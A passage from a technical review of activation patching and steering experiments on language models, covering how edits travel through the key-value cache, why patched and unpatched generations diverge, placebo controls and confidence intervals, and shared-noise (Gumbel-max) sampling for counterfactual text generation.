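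They then split the 22 directions into nine that the output layer reads to choose the next digit and 13 that it can't read. This let them patch the two groups from different problems. For example, the patched prompt might be 17 + 14, with the nine readable directions copied from a problem whose answer is 52 and the 13 unreadable ones from a problem whose answer is 57. The model wrote the answer from the unreadable directions' problem, here 57, in 69.2% of cases. When the unreadable directions came from an unrelated number instead, this fell to 8.9%.

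To trace the effect through the cache, Juan and colleagues kept the edited cache, fed in the shared first digit (5), and made no further edit. They compared this with a patch that took both groups from the problem with the answer 52:

| Source of the readable directions | Source of the unreadable directions | Average probability of 2 | Average probability of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 0.824 | 0.010 |
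| 52 | 57 | 0.040 | 0.737 |

The digits stand for the corresponding digits in 1,536 sampled combinations of problems. In the second condition, the digit from the unreadable directions was the model's top prediction in 77.6% of cases. The text was the same in both conditions, so the whole difference came through the hidden state. The patch barely affected the first digit, whose average probability was 0.963 in one condition and 0.965 in the other.

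Patching experiments inherited single-token measures, which can miss this effect. Patching the 13 unreadable directions alone produced the other problem's complete answer in only 3.2 to 6.4% of cases, depending on the task, because the first digit usually stayed the same. An experimenter who looked only at the first token's logits could conclude that these directions hardly matter, even though they largely determine the second token. The same division of roles between directions appeared in a second model, Ministral-3-14B.

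### From a small hidden change to a different word

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied a much smaller edit. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30 and raised the activation of one MLP neuron in layer 29 (counting from zero) just before the answer, which changed it from 17 to 15. Both answers start with 1, and the edit ended before the model processed that digit, so the difference in the second digit had to come from the cache.

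The edit could change cache entries only at that one position and only in layers 30 to 35. Copying all of these entries into the other run reproduced the other run's prediction exactly, as it must, since nothing else differed. Copying the entries from only two layers was more informative:

| Cache when the model processes "1" | Log-probability of 7 minus that of 5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | +0.390 | 17 |
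| Unedited, with edited entries in layers 32–33 | +0.104 | 17 |
| Edited, with unedited entries in layers 32–33 | +0.257 | 17 |
| Edited | −0.030 | 15 |

Each swap moved the margin by about 0.29 nats, or 68% of the full effect. Only restoring the layers changed the answer, because the edited run was very close to a tie and the unedited run was not. Counting changed answers would therefore misleadingly suggest that transferring these layers doesn't work. Within these layers, swapping only the values gave 54% of the full effect and swapping only the keys gave 14%.

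Huang and Liu also varied the strength of the edit. The margin moved gradually, but the written answer switched abruptly between 87.5% and 100% of the chosen strength. The edit existed only in the hidden state until that switch, after which the second digit also differed and any further text would have continued from a different number.

This was the only one of 199 measured conditions in which an edit changed the most likely answer, and Huang and Liu selected the prompt for that reason. In the unedited run, 17 and 15 were only 0.39 nats apart, while the median gap across the 18 prompts tested was almost 20. On a different prompt, a slightly stronger edit moved the margin between 7 and 5 from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed at 17. Hidden changes of this size may be common, but they show up in the text only when two tokens are nearly tied.

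### An intervention that works mainly through words

Results from long reasoning texts suggest the opposite. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) added a vector at paragraph breaks to steer Qwen3 models away from rechecking their work. On the full GSM8K test, this shortened the 1.7B model's answers by 45.8% and reduced accuracy by 0.82 percentage points.

To measure how much the edited cache entries affected later tokens, Vitenko ran 789 steered answers to hard questions (1.93 million tokens in total) through the model twice, with and without the steering. For the roughly 1% of tokens that came immediately after a steered break, steering changed the probability of the written token by a median factor of 793. For all other tokens, which steering could affect only through the cache, the median factor was 1.00, and 99.1% of the factors were between 0.8 and 1.2.

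Judging by these figures, the steering seems to work mainly by changing how each paragraph opens. If a paragraph starts with "Therefore" instead of "Wait", the model carries on with the solution without needing a lasting hidden change. A second comparison, on 400 mathematics questions, supports this. Vitenko left the activations alone and banned eight words of doubt, such as "Wait" and "But", from the start of paragraphs. That saved 24.8% of the tokens, against 32.2% for full-strength steering. The ban isn't an exact substitute, because it pushes the model towards different words from those that steering favours, and in one example the model went on checking its work in Chinese.

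However, the cache test probably understates how much of the effect travels through the hidden state. Many tokens in a mathematical solution are almost certain given the text so far, so their probabilities can hardly rise and will fall noticeably only if the logits change a lot. Comparing the whole next-token distribution would be more sensitive than comparing the probability of the token that the model wrote. Also, 0.9% of the 1.9 million tokens, or about 22 per answer, still fall outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. A change at one of these tokens could matter if the reasoning could take a different direction there.

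Vitenko's results don't really conflict with Berg and Kaiser's. Berg and Kaiser steered whole turns and then asked about what they had steered. Vitenko steered a small fraction of the tokens and averaged over everything that followed, most of which had little to do with whether to recheck. How much of the effect travels through each channel seems to depend on how many tokens the intervention covers and whether those tokens are relevant to the measured token.

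### What remains after the intervention stops

Using a similar fixed-text design, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Introspection* that the hidden-state channel can carry specific content. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B towards a concept, such as death or music, while it cached a fixed first exchange. They then switched the steering off, added a fixed question about whether someone had injected a concept, and measured the probability of "yes".

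When the first message included a document explaining how earlier internal states can reach later tokens, steering raised this probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, it rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Steering also had almost no effect on questions with obvious answers, but it shifted answers to questions the model often gets wrong by up to 25.8 percentage points, so part of the effect may be a general push towards "yes" when the model is unsure.

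The model could also often pick the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine, which a general push couldn't explain. At a late layer and with the most favourable prompt, its predictions carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. It identified "programming" almost every time and never identified "cats" or "bread". This is enough to show that a trace of the concept persists, though Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that it doesn't prove the model recognises the intervention as such.

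They also used the logit lens, which converts the activations at intermediate layers into token probabilities. After steering, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. An earlier intervention can therefore have a large effect inside the model but almost none on the words, so an experimenter who reads only the output would miss it.

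It is less clear how long such traces last. Berg and Kaiser cite Sauers and colleagues (2026), who found that short steering interventions can leave emotion-related traces in the activations hundreds of tokens later. Such a trace is evidence for the hidden-state channel only if the steered and unsteered runs contain the same text, because emotional words in the text would also leave a trace.

It's also unclear whether the model turns an edit into a new internal state or just keeps a copy of the added vector. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this within a single forward pass by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one, which left in place everything the layers in between had computed. In all 14 cases, seven in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model, the effect on the task disappeared unless the subtraction came late in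 the network. Much of the effect first survived when the vector was subtracted at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama, so for most of the pass it still depended on the vector itself. A similar test on the cache would subtract the vector's direct contribution from the stored keys and values after steering ends, then check whether the effect persists in later tokens.

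## Why do patched and unpatched generations drift apart?

A patched run often begins with the same words as the unpatched run. The divergence point is the first position at which the two runs choose different tokens. If one run continues the Colosseum prompt with "Rome, Italy, and it" and the other with "Rome, Italy, where", the divergence point is position 10. The text is the same in both runs up to position 9, so any difference in their predictions up to that point can come only from the patch or from rounding. From position 10 onwards, the runs also process different words.

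### How long do two runs stay identical?

Suppose that two runs which have agreed so far choose the same next token with probability $a$. They then stay identical for $n$ tokens with probability $a^n$, which can fall quickly:

| Agreement per token | 30 tokens | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 74% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 97% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

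In real text, the agreement $a_t$ varies from token to token, and the probability of staying identical for $n$ tokens is the product $a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n$. For example, a 300-token answer might have 290 safe positions, where $a_t = 0.9999$, and ten uncertain ones, where $a_t = 0.75$. The runs would finish identical about 5% of the time, just as with a constant 0.99, but the ten uncertain positions would cause nearly all the splits. If the first of them is token 40, 99.6% of pairs would still be identical just before it, compared with 68% under a constant 0.99.

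The agreement rate also varies between prompts. If half the prompts have $a = 1$ and the other half have $a = 0.98$, the average is again 0.99, but half of all pairs are still identical after 300 tokens. The average agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how long texts stay identical. Plotting the share of pairs still identical at each length is safer.

### A few positions carry most of the risk

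Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured how unevenly a model's uncertainty is spread across tokens. They had Qwen3-8B solve competition mathematics problems and computed the entropy of its next-token distribution, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, at over a million tokens. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which is roughly the entropy when one token has a probability of 99.9%. Only 20% were above 0.672, about the entropy of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "however" and "suppose", while the most certain ones often completed a word or a formula.

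Two unpatched runs that sample with separate random draws pick the same token at a given position with probability $\sum_v p_v^2$. This is 0.998 when the top token has a probability of 99.9%, but only 0.52 for a 60/40 choice. A handful of such choices will almost certainly separate the texts even without a patch, unless the runs share their random draws.

Some of these choices also determine the answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such choices in GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They generated a text by greedy decoding, went back to each token, substituted each alternative that had a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. In one example, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. Until token 34, the most common final answer among the continuations was the right one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the greedy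 text named "Mia", and after that almost all continuations ended with Mia Sara.

They also estimated the probability that the model finishes a text without sampling an alternative that greatly changes the distribution of answers. This probability averaged only 13 to 33% in each of seven tasks. Small risks accumulated over most of the text, and a few tokens added large ones.

The method needed about a million generated tokens per question, so Bigelow and colleagues analysed only 30 questions per task. *Forking Fast* (2026), which looks for versions that need less computation, describes the same pattern of long stable stretches separated by sharp changes. It also warns that with few samples, random noise can look like a sharp change.

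Many splits matter much less. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model for which "company" and "company's" are both likely next words, so the entropy is high but the meaning is nearly the same either way. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens planned the reasoning, and most of the others only varied the phrasing. The divergence point therefore marks where the wording of two texts first differs, but their content may not differ until much later, if at all.

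### Why doesn't greedy decoding prevent a split?

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the model still has to choose between tokens with nearly equal logits. Let $z(v)$ be the logit of token $v$ in the unpatched run, $\delta(v)$ the change that the patch makes to it, and $v^*$ the unpatched run's choice. Leaving exact ties aside, the patched run chooses a different token if and only if, for some $v$,

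$$\delta(v) - \delta(v^*) > z(v^*) - z(v).$$

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) states this condition for rounding errors, but the same algebra applies to a patch. Suppose "and" has a logit of 15.30 and "where" has 15.28. A patch that raises "where" by 0.03 and leaves "and" alone changes the text. A patch that raises both by 5 does not, and neither does one that raises only "where" by 4 at a position with "and" ahead by 6. An early split can therefore come from a tiny effect at a near tie, and a late split doesn't mean the patch was weak.

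*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples of how much can follow from one such switch. The study compared Llama-3.2-3B's greedy solutions to school mathematics problems before and after weakening an internal direction that makes the model favour common tokens. In one example, the unmodified model wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and then left the birthday host out of the count. With the direction weakened, the next word was "invited" instead of the comma, and the solution included the host and reached the right answer. In all three examples, the unmodified model had ranked the new token second or third. The examples were selected as illustrations, and the study doesn't test whether the changed word alone would have produced the same result.

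### Rounding can split two runs of the same model

Two greedy runs can split even when neither is patched. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in which $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A language model computes many long sums, and the software groups their terms differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of texts it processes at once. The Colosseum prompt can therefore get slightly different logits on its own than in a batch of 32.

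Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending in "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Later near ties must have split these groups further, since the most common complete text appeared only 78 times. The same request can give different results because some operations depend on batch size, which on a server varies with how many other requests arrive at the same moment. After Thinking Machines rewrote the operations to give the same result at any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten operations took 42 seconds instead of 26.

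The number format also affects how often generations split. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores 7 bits of a number's fractional part, FP16 stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran greedy decoding in 12 setups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems, the 12 texts were not all identical for over 90% of problems in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Two particular setups would produce different texts less often. On a harder set of 30 problems, the model's accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups.

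At one split, the reported probabilities in one setup were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In another setup, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The difference between the two logits therefore changed by about 0.125. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step could account for the change.

Du and colleagues changed only the number format, from bfloat16 to FP16, on the same GPU. Depending on the model and task, 49 to 100% of greedy texts diverged, although none was longer than 256 tokens. For models outside the Qwen family, the median divergence came at token 34 to 50. With TinyLlama, 59 of 100 mathematics answers diverged, and in 30 of those the top two logits were exactly tied at the point of divergence. The errors accumulated across the layers were about as large in the texts that didn't diverge,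 so whether an error changed the text depended mainly on how close the top two logits were.

### Cached and recomputed runs

Caching should not change the text mathematically, but it can change the order of the sums. Thinking Machines gives the example of software that processes attention in blocks of 32 positions. If 80 positions are already in the cache and 48 are new, software that handles them separately needs three blocks for the cached positions and two for the new ones. Processing all 128 positions together takes four blocks, so the model adds the same terms in different groups.

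Qasim and colleagues nevertheless found no difference between greedy decoding with and without a cache. Each of the six models produced the same 30 tokens both ways, but that is only 180 tokens in total. If they are treated as independent trials, the result is still compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 1.7% per token, and at that rate fewer than 1% of 300-token texts would match. Du and colleagues found that more than half of the splits caused by a change of format came after token 30, so a 30-token test would have missed most of them.

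Longer runs do diverge. A test posted in *KV Graft Steering*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, generated 400 tokens from Qwen2.5-3B with and without a cache, using the same random seed for each pair. The four pairs diverged at tokens 135, 19, 26 and 50. Two ways of preparing the cache gave identical texts for all four seeds. At each point of divergence, the top token was the same in both runs and the largest logit difference was between 0.14 and 0.19, so greedy decoding would have chosen the same token in both runs at these positions.

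*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) reports a much stronger result, with cached and recomputed runs differing in all 31,500 pairs in FP16. This figure is doubtful because the next-token probabilities differed far more than rounding should allow, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence above 10. In the paper's own comparison of number formats, the FP16 divergence was only about 0.11, and about 1% of tokens or texts changed. The average above 10 may include predictions made after the texts had split, or the two generation loops may have differed in some other way. The format comparison found no changes in FP32, which supports rounding as the cause of the smaller effect.

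The patched and unpatched runs therefore need the same hardware, number format, batch size and cache setting. FP32 removes most of the remaining noise, but Yuan and colleagues report that it takes about twice the memory and running time of bfloat16. Even with these measures, the patch itself can change which token is chosen when the top candidates are nearly tied.

### What is lost after the split?

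After the divergence point, the same position number no longer refers to the same word or role. In the Feynman texts, if each word and comma is one token, the positions line up like this:

| Position in the answer | 103 | 104 | 105 | 106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 992 texts | Queens | , | New | York |
| 8 texts | New | York | City | (next word) |

Comparing the activations at position 104 means comparing those for a comma with those for "York". The difference could be large even though both texts give a correct birthplace and the model is the same. If one run has a patch, the difference combines the effects of the patch, the current token, and everything written since the split. By position 150, one text might be describing Feynman's parents and the other his schooling.

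Matching the two occurrences of "York" helps a little, but "York" after "Queens, New" still has a different context from "York" after "in New". Other position-by-position measures, such as the share of matching tokens or the average difference in probabilities, have the same problem. A single extra word can leave two nearly identical paragraphs with almost no matching positions.

Comparing only the positions before the split keeps the context the same, but it tends to underestimate the average effect, because these are the positions where the patch wasn't strong enough to change the word. Feeding both runs a fixed text avoids this selection bias, although it doesn't measure what happens when the model generates its own text.

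Outcomes that don't depend on position remain comparable, such as the final answer, whether the model refuses, what language it writes in, and whether its program passes a test. Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B wrote the same tokens in both formats for only 26.2% of programming problems, but the programs' test results agreed for 97.6%. Outcomes aren't always this stable. Only 17 of TinyLlama's 59 mathematics answers that diverged ended with the same number.

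### How often would the answer have changed anyway?

A changed answer is weak evidence that a patch had an effect if small numerical differences also change answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, switching between bfloat16 and FP16 changed whether the answer was right on 19 of 100 mathematics problems. Nine answers were right only in bfloat16 and ten only in FP16, so overall accuracy hardly moved (27% against 28%). For Llama-3.2-3B, the switch changed whether the answer was right on only 2% of problems. Experimenters therefore need to measure how often answers change without a patch for their own model and task.

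Repeated unpatched runs measure how much the answers vary when the model samples. Under greedy decoding, they may be less informative than they look. In tests by Du and colleagues, repeated runs in one format were identical to the last bit because every repeat made the same rounding errors. An answer that never changes across such repeats could still depend on a near tie. Repeating the run with a slightly different batch size can reveal some of these cases.

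A placebo patch also shows how often an irrelevant disturbance changes the answer. It has to be the same size as the real patch. A natural measure of size is $\|h' - h\| / \|h\|$, where $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ is its replacement. *U-Space* (2026) similarly sets steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, so that one setting produces the same relative change at different positions and layers. If the Louvre patch moves an activation by 40% of its length, the placebo should too.

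The content of the placebo also matters. A random direction is easy to generate, but the model may barely respond to it, which would make the real patch look more specific than it is. The change produced by an unrelated prompt, say one about baking bread, is probably a stricter control once scaled to the right length. It's best to use several placebos, since any one may happen to push the model towards a particular answer.

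### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter has 100 prompts and samples 20 answers to each under every condition. The reference for each prompt is the model's most common answer in a separate set of unpatched runs. Any answer that differs from the reference counts as a flip.

| Condition | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Unpatched, sampled again | 12% |
| Placebo patch | 20% |
| Real patch | 30% |

Without a patch, 12% of answers differ from the reference. A placebo, meaning an irrelevant disturbance of the same size as the patch, raises this to 20%, and the real patch raises it to 30%. The effect to report is therefore the 10-point difference between the real patch and the placebo, which comes from the patch's content, rather than the full 30%.

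If the 2,000 answers in each condition were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would be 10 ± 2.7 points. But they aren't, because some prompts flip almost every time and others never do. A better method is to calculate the difference $d_i$ between the real and placebo flip rates for each prompt $i$, and then use the spread of these differences:

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{K}},$$

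where $\bar d$ is their mean, $s_d$ their standard deviation and $K$ the number of prompts. If $s_d$ is 30 points, the interval is 10 ± 5.9, or roughly 4 to 16 points. With only 25 prompts and the same spread, it would be 10 ± 11.8 and would include zero. Extra prompts are worth more here than extra samples. Doubling the number of prompts to 200 would narrow the interval to about ± 4.2, while even unlimited samples from the original 100 couldn't bring it below about ± 5.2. The experimenter can also resample whole prompts, as Loos and Eberle did for their cache patches, which doesn't assume that the mean difference follows a bell curve.

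Greedy decoding gives only one answer per prompt and condition, so the strength of the evidence depends on which prompts flipped. Suppose 30 of the 100 prompts flip under the patch and 20 under the placebo. If 15 flip under both, 15 flip only under the patch and 5 only under the placebo. A split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time if the patch and placebo were equally disruptive. If only 5 flip under both, the counts are 25 and 15, and that probability rises to about 15%. This comparison is McNemar's test, which Du and colleagues use for their paired runs.

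It also helps to record which answer replaced the reference. Suppose the source run's answer accounts for 11 of the 30 points under the real patch but only 1 of the 20 under the placebo. Other answers then account for 19 points in both conditions, so the whole 10-point difference comes from the answer the patch was meant to produce. If the extra flips were instead scattered over unrelated answers, the real patch might only have been more disruptive than a placebo of the same size.

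## Can the same random seed keep two generations comparable?

When a model samples its tokens, two runs can differ just because they drew different random numbers. Using the same seed gives both runs the same stream of random numbers, but it doesn't guarantee the same text.

Suppose the first random number is 0.42. A simple sampler lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains that number. If "Rome" covers 0 to 0.5 in the unpatched run, the sampler picks "Rome". If the patch shrinks that interval so that it ends at 0.3, the sampler picks a different token. The experimenter wants to see changes like this, because only the patch differed. The comparison works only if both runs use the same random number for the same choice, which the seed doesn't guarantee.

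### How the pairing breaks

Any extra random draw shifts the numbers that later events receive. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes this problem in epidemic simulations, using the example of a vaccine with zero efficacy. The code draws a number for each vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine worked. Nobody gains protection, but every later event receives a number that belonged to a different event in the baseline.

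A placebo patch can cause the same problem if the code draws its random direction from the generator that also samples the tokens. A direction with 4,096 entries uses up thousands of random numbers before the first token, so the answer could change even if the patch had zero strength. Drawing the direction from a separate generator avoids this.

Batching can also break the pairing. If the sampler draws one block of random numbers for the whole batch, the numbers each prompt gets can depend on its place in the batch and on how many other texts are still being generated. A patched answer that ends early may therefore change the numbers used for the rest of the batch.

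Restarting partway through an answer is another source of error. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, point out that reusing the seed isn't enough when the model continues from an edited text, because the first regenerated token would receive the random numbers that originally chose the first token of the answer. They instead save the random number generator's state at every step and restore it when they regenerate that step.

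Sometimes a run's seed doesn't control the language model's sampling. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), a study of simulated traders, recorded a seed for every run, but it controlled only the starting conditions and the order of actions. The language model sampled with the server's default settings and no seed of its own, so the study treats its paired differences as containing sampling noise. A second experiment in the study sets a seed for each call to the model.

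A self-patch with sampling on is a good test for most of these errors. Passing it doesn't prove the pairing is right, though, because a real patch may change the length of an answer or run code that the self-patch does not.

### Labelling each random number

Buffalo and colleagues recommend computing each random number from a label for the event that needs it, instead of taking the next number in a stream. Counter-based generators, such as Philox, make this possible. For text generation, the noise could be a function

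$$U = g(\text{seed}, \text{prompt}, \text{sample}, \text{position}, \text{token}).$$

The list omits the condition (unpatched, patched or placebo) so that all conditions share the same noise. Extra draws and changes to the batch then don't affect this noise.

The seed includes the sample number because otherwise all 20 answers to a prompt would be identical. It includes the prompt so that different prompts don't share random numbers. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) compared multiple-choice runs in which every answer had its own seed with a run in which all questions shared one. With a shared seed, random numbers that favour the letter "B" at some step favour it in every question answered at that step. In that run, groups of questions tended to be right or wrong together, largely according to the letter of the correct answer. Ali found no detectable grouping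 in the 12 runs with separate seeds. Confidence intervals that treat prompts as independent would therefore be unreliable if the prompts shared random numbers.

### One choice, six levels of agreement

Even with correctly labelled noise, the sampler affects how often two runs agree. Suppose the patch moves some probability from "Rome" to "Paris" and leaves "Italy" alone:

| | Rome | Paris | Italy |
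|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched, $p$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Patched, $q$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The two runs choose the same word this often:

| How the runs draw their tokens | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | 34% |
| One shared uniform number, order Rome, Paris, Italy | 80% |
| One shared uniform number, order Rome, Italy, Paris | 60% |
| One shared uniform number, most likely word first in each run | 20% |
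| Shared Gumbel noise | 77% |
| Best possible | 80% |

With independent draws, the two runs agree with probability $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.34$. With one shared uniform number and the original order, they disagree only when that number falls between 0.3 and 0.5, where the unpatched run picks "Rome" and the patched run picks "Paris".

Swapping "Paris" and "Italy" in the vocabulary changes no probabilities, but the interval for "Italy" is then 0.5–0.7 in the unpatched run and 0.3–0.5 in the patched run. The two runs now choose different tokens whenever the random number falls between 0.3 and 0.7. In a real vocabulary, moving probability from an early token to a late one shifts the intervals of all the tokens in between.

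The fourth row can arise by accident, because some code for top-p sampling (which keeps only the most likely tokens) sorts the tokens by probability before drawing. Both runs then have the same sorted probabilities, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so with a shared random number they always draw the same rank. But the top-ranked token is "Rome" in one run and "Paris" in the other. The runs agree only when they draw "Italy", which is less often than they would agree with independent draws.

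No method can make the two runs choose the same token more than 80% of the time. Both runs can choose a given token at most as often as the smaller of its two probabilities, so the limit is $0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2$. A coupling is a way of drawing two outcomes jointly, and a maximal coupling reaches this limit. The usual construction needs both probability distributions before it can draw the token, so the runs have to proceed together. Gumbel noise comes close to the limit without requiring the runs to proceed together.

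### Where the 77% comes from

Gumbel-max sampling gives every token $v$ its own uniform random number $u_v$, converts it into Gumbel noise, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$g_v = -\log(-\log u_v), \qquad \text{token} = \arg\max_v\,(\log p_v + g_v).$$

This produces the right probabilities because the token with the highest total also has the smallest value of $e^{-(\log p_v + g_v)} = -\log(u_v)/p_v$, which behaves like a random waiting time with rate $p_v$. Each token has the shortest wait with probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Raw logits can replace $\log p_v$ because they differ from it by the same constant for every token, so the same token has the highest total.

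Now let both runs use the same $g$. They both choose token $i$ if it beats every other token $j$ in both runs:

$$g_i + \log p_i > g_j + \log p_j \quad \text{and} \quad g_i + \log q_i > g_j + \log q_j.$$

Only the stricter condition matters, so the two combine into

$$g_i > g_j + \log r_{ij}, \qquad r_{ij} = \max\!\left(\frac{p_j}{p_i}, \frac{q_j}{q_i}\right).$$

This is another race, in which token $i$ has rate 1 and each competitor has rate $r_{ij}$. Therefore

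$$P(\text{both choose } i) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} r_{ij}}.$$

For "Rome", this is $1/(1 + 5/3 + 2/3) = 0.3$, and "Paris" gives the same. For "Italy", it is $1/(1 + 5/2 + 5/2) = 1/6$. The sum is 0.767. The full set of joint probabilities is:

| | Patched: Rome | Patched: Paris | Patched: Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched: Rome | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| Unpatched: Paris | 0 | 0.300 | 0 |
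| Unpatched: Italy | 0 | 0.033 | 0.167 |

"Rome" and "Paris" match as often as possible. All the loss compared with the best coupling comes from "Italy", which sometimes changes even though its probability does not.

With Gumbel noise, the runs always disagree less than twice as often as under the best possible coupling. Let $d$ be the probability that they disagree under the best coupling. Since $r_{ij}$ is at most $\max(p_j, q_j)/\min(p_i, q_i)$, the probability that they agree with Gumbel noise is at least $(1-d)/(1+d)$. If the patch changes the distribution only slightly, so that $d = 0.01$, they agree at least 98% of the time.

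The order of the vocabulary no longer matters, and an experimenter can add a placebo weeks later by reusing the same noise. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), PyTorch's default sampler works this way, so a shared seed can produce this coupling with no extra code, as long as nothing shifts the random number stream.

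The benefit over a whole text can be large. Suppose an answer has ten uncertain positions, each a 60/40 choice that the patch turns into 55/45. With independent draws, the patched and unpatched runs agree at each position 51% of the time and at all ten only 0.1% of the time. With shared Gumbel noise, they agree at each position 95% of the time and at all ten 60% of the time.

### Gumbel-max as a causal model

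A structural causal model writes each variable as a fixed function of its causes and a separate noise term. For a language model with Gumbel-max sampling, the equation for the token at position $t$ is

$$w_t = \arg\max_v\,\big[\ell(v; w_{<t}) + g_t(v)\big],$$

where $\ell(v; w_{<t})$ is the logit of token $v$ after the earlier text. Once the noise is fixed, the whole text is determined. A patch changes the function $\ell$ and leaves the noise alone. The patched text is then a counterfactual in the strict sense, meaning the outcome of the same random events under a different mechanism. Sampling a new text from the patched model shows only what it tends to write.

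Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, introduced a condition, counterfactual stability, to rule out some implausible counterfactuals. If the original outcome was $i$, the outcome under the intervention may be a different one, $j$, only if

$$\frac{q_j}{p_j} > \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

In other words, the intervention must have raised the chance of $j$ relative to $i$. They prove that Gumbel-max sampling satisfies this. In the joint table, "Paris" therefore never changes to anything else, because its probability grew by the largest factor.

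Sampling with one uniform number can violate the condition. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes whose probabilities change from (0.25, 0.25, 0.3, 0.2) to (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5). If the second outcome occurred originally and the outcomes are in numerical order, the same random number now gives the third outcome, although the intervention made the third less likely and left the second's probability unchanged. If the third and fourth outcomes swap places in the order, the same number gives the fourth.

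Stability is a weaker guarantee than it may sound. For example, it allows "Italy" to change to "Paris". Chatzi and colleagues also cite Haugh and Singal, who found cases where the condition permits counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. Top-p and top-k sampling can also break stability, because removing tokens changes the relative chances of those that remain.

### How long does shared noise hold two texts together?

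Chatzi and colleagues tested this on answers by two 8-billion-parameter models to 2,000 user questions. They replaced one random token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half, then regenerated the rest with either the original noise or fresh noise. Reusing the noise gave continuations closer to the original by edit distance, including with top-p and top-k sampling. Reusing a single uniform number per token also helped, but less than reusing Gumbel noise.

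One of their examples is a short story about a Captain Lyra, who finds treasure and loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With the original noise, the new story repeated the original's next sentence and the start of the one after it, then diverged and ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. With fresh noise, the wording changed within a few tokens. So shared noise can delay divergence, but it can't prevent it when the intervention changes the probabilities.

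It is also less useful after the split, especially if one text gains a word. Suppose the two runs write:

| Position | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | Italy | , | and | it |
| Patched | in | Italy | , | and |

In the unpatched run, the noise for position 10 determined whether the model wrote "and" or "where". The patched run makes that choice at position 11, using the noise that produced "it" in the unpatched run. From here on, the two runs use different noise for equivalent choices, so they make those choices almost independently.

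When experimenters make the edit themselves, they can realign the noise. Chatzi and colleagues deleted the word "trusty" from the first sentence of the Lyra story and resumed generation with the noise for the first regenerated step. The story stayed the same until its last few words. But a patched model can add or drop words anywhere, so there may be no clear place to realign.

*Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) offers a partial solution. Its method carries most of the noise over from one position to the next instead of drawing a completely new set, while still following the model's probabilities. This correlates the choices at different positions, so a shift by one word should disrupt the comparison less. The method was designed to produce consistent answers, so an experimenter would need to check that it also helps with patched runs.

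### Recovering the noise behind an existing text

Often nobody saved the noise. Hindsight sampling draws noise that is consistent with a text already written. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, apply it to language models as follows, for each position:

1. Compute the logits $\ell_v$ that the unpatched model gives after the preceding text.
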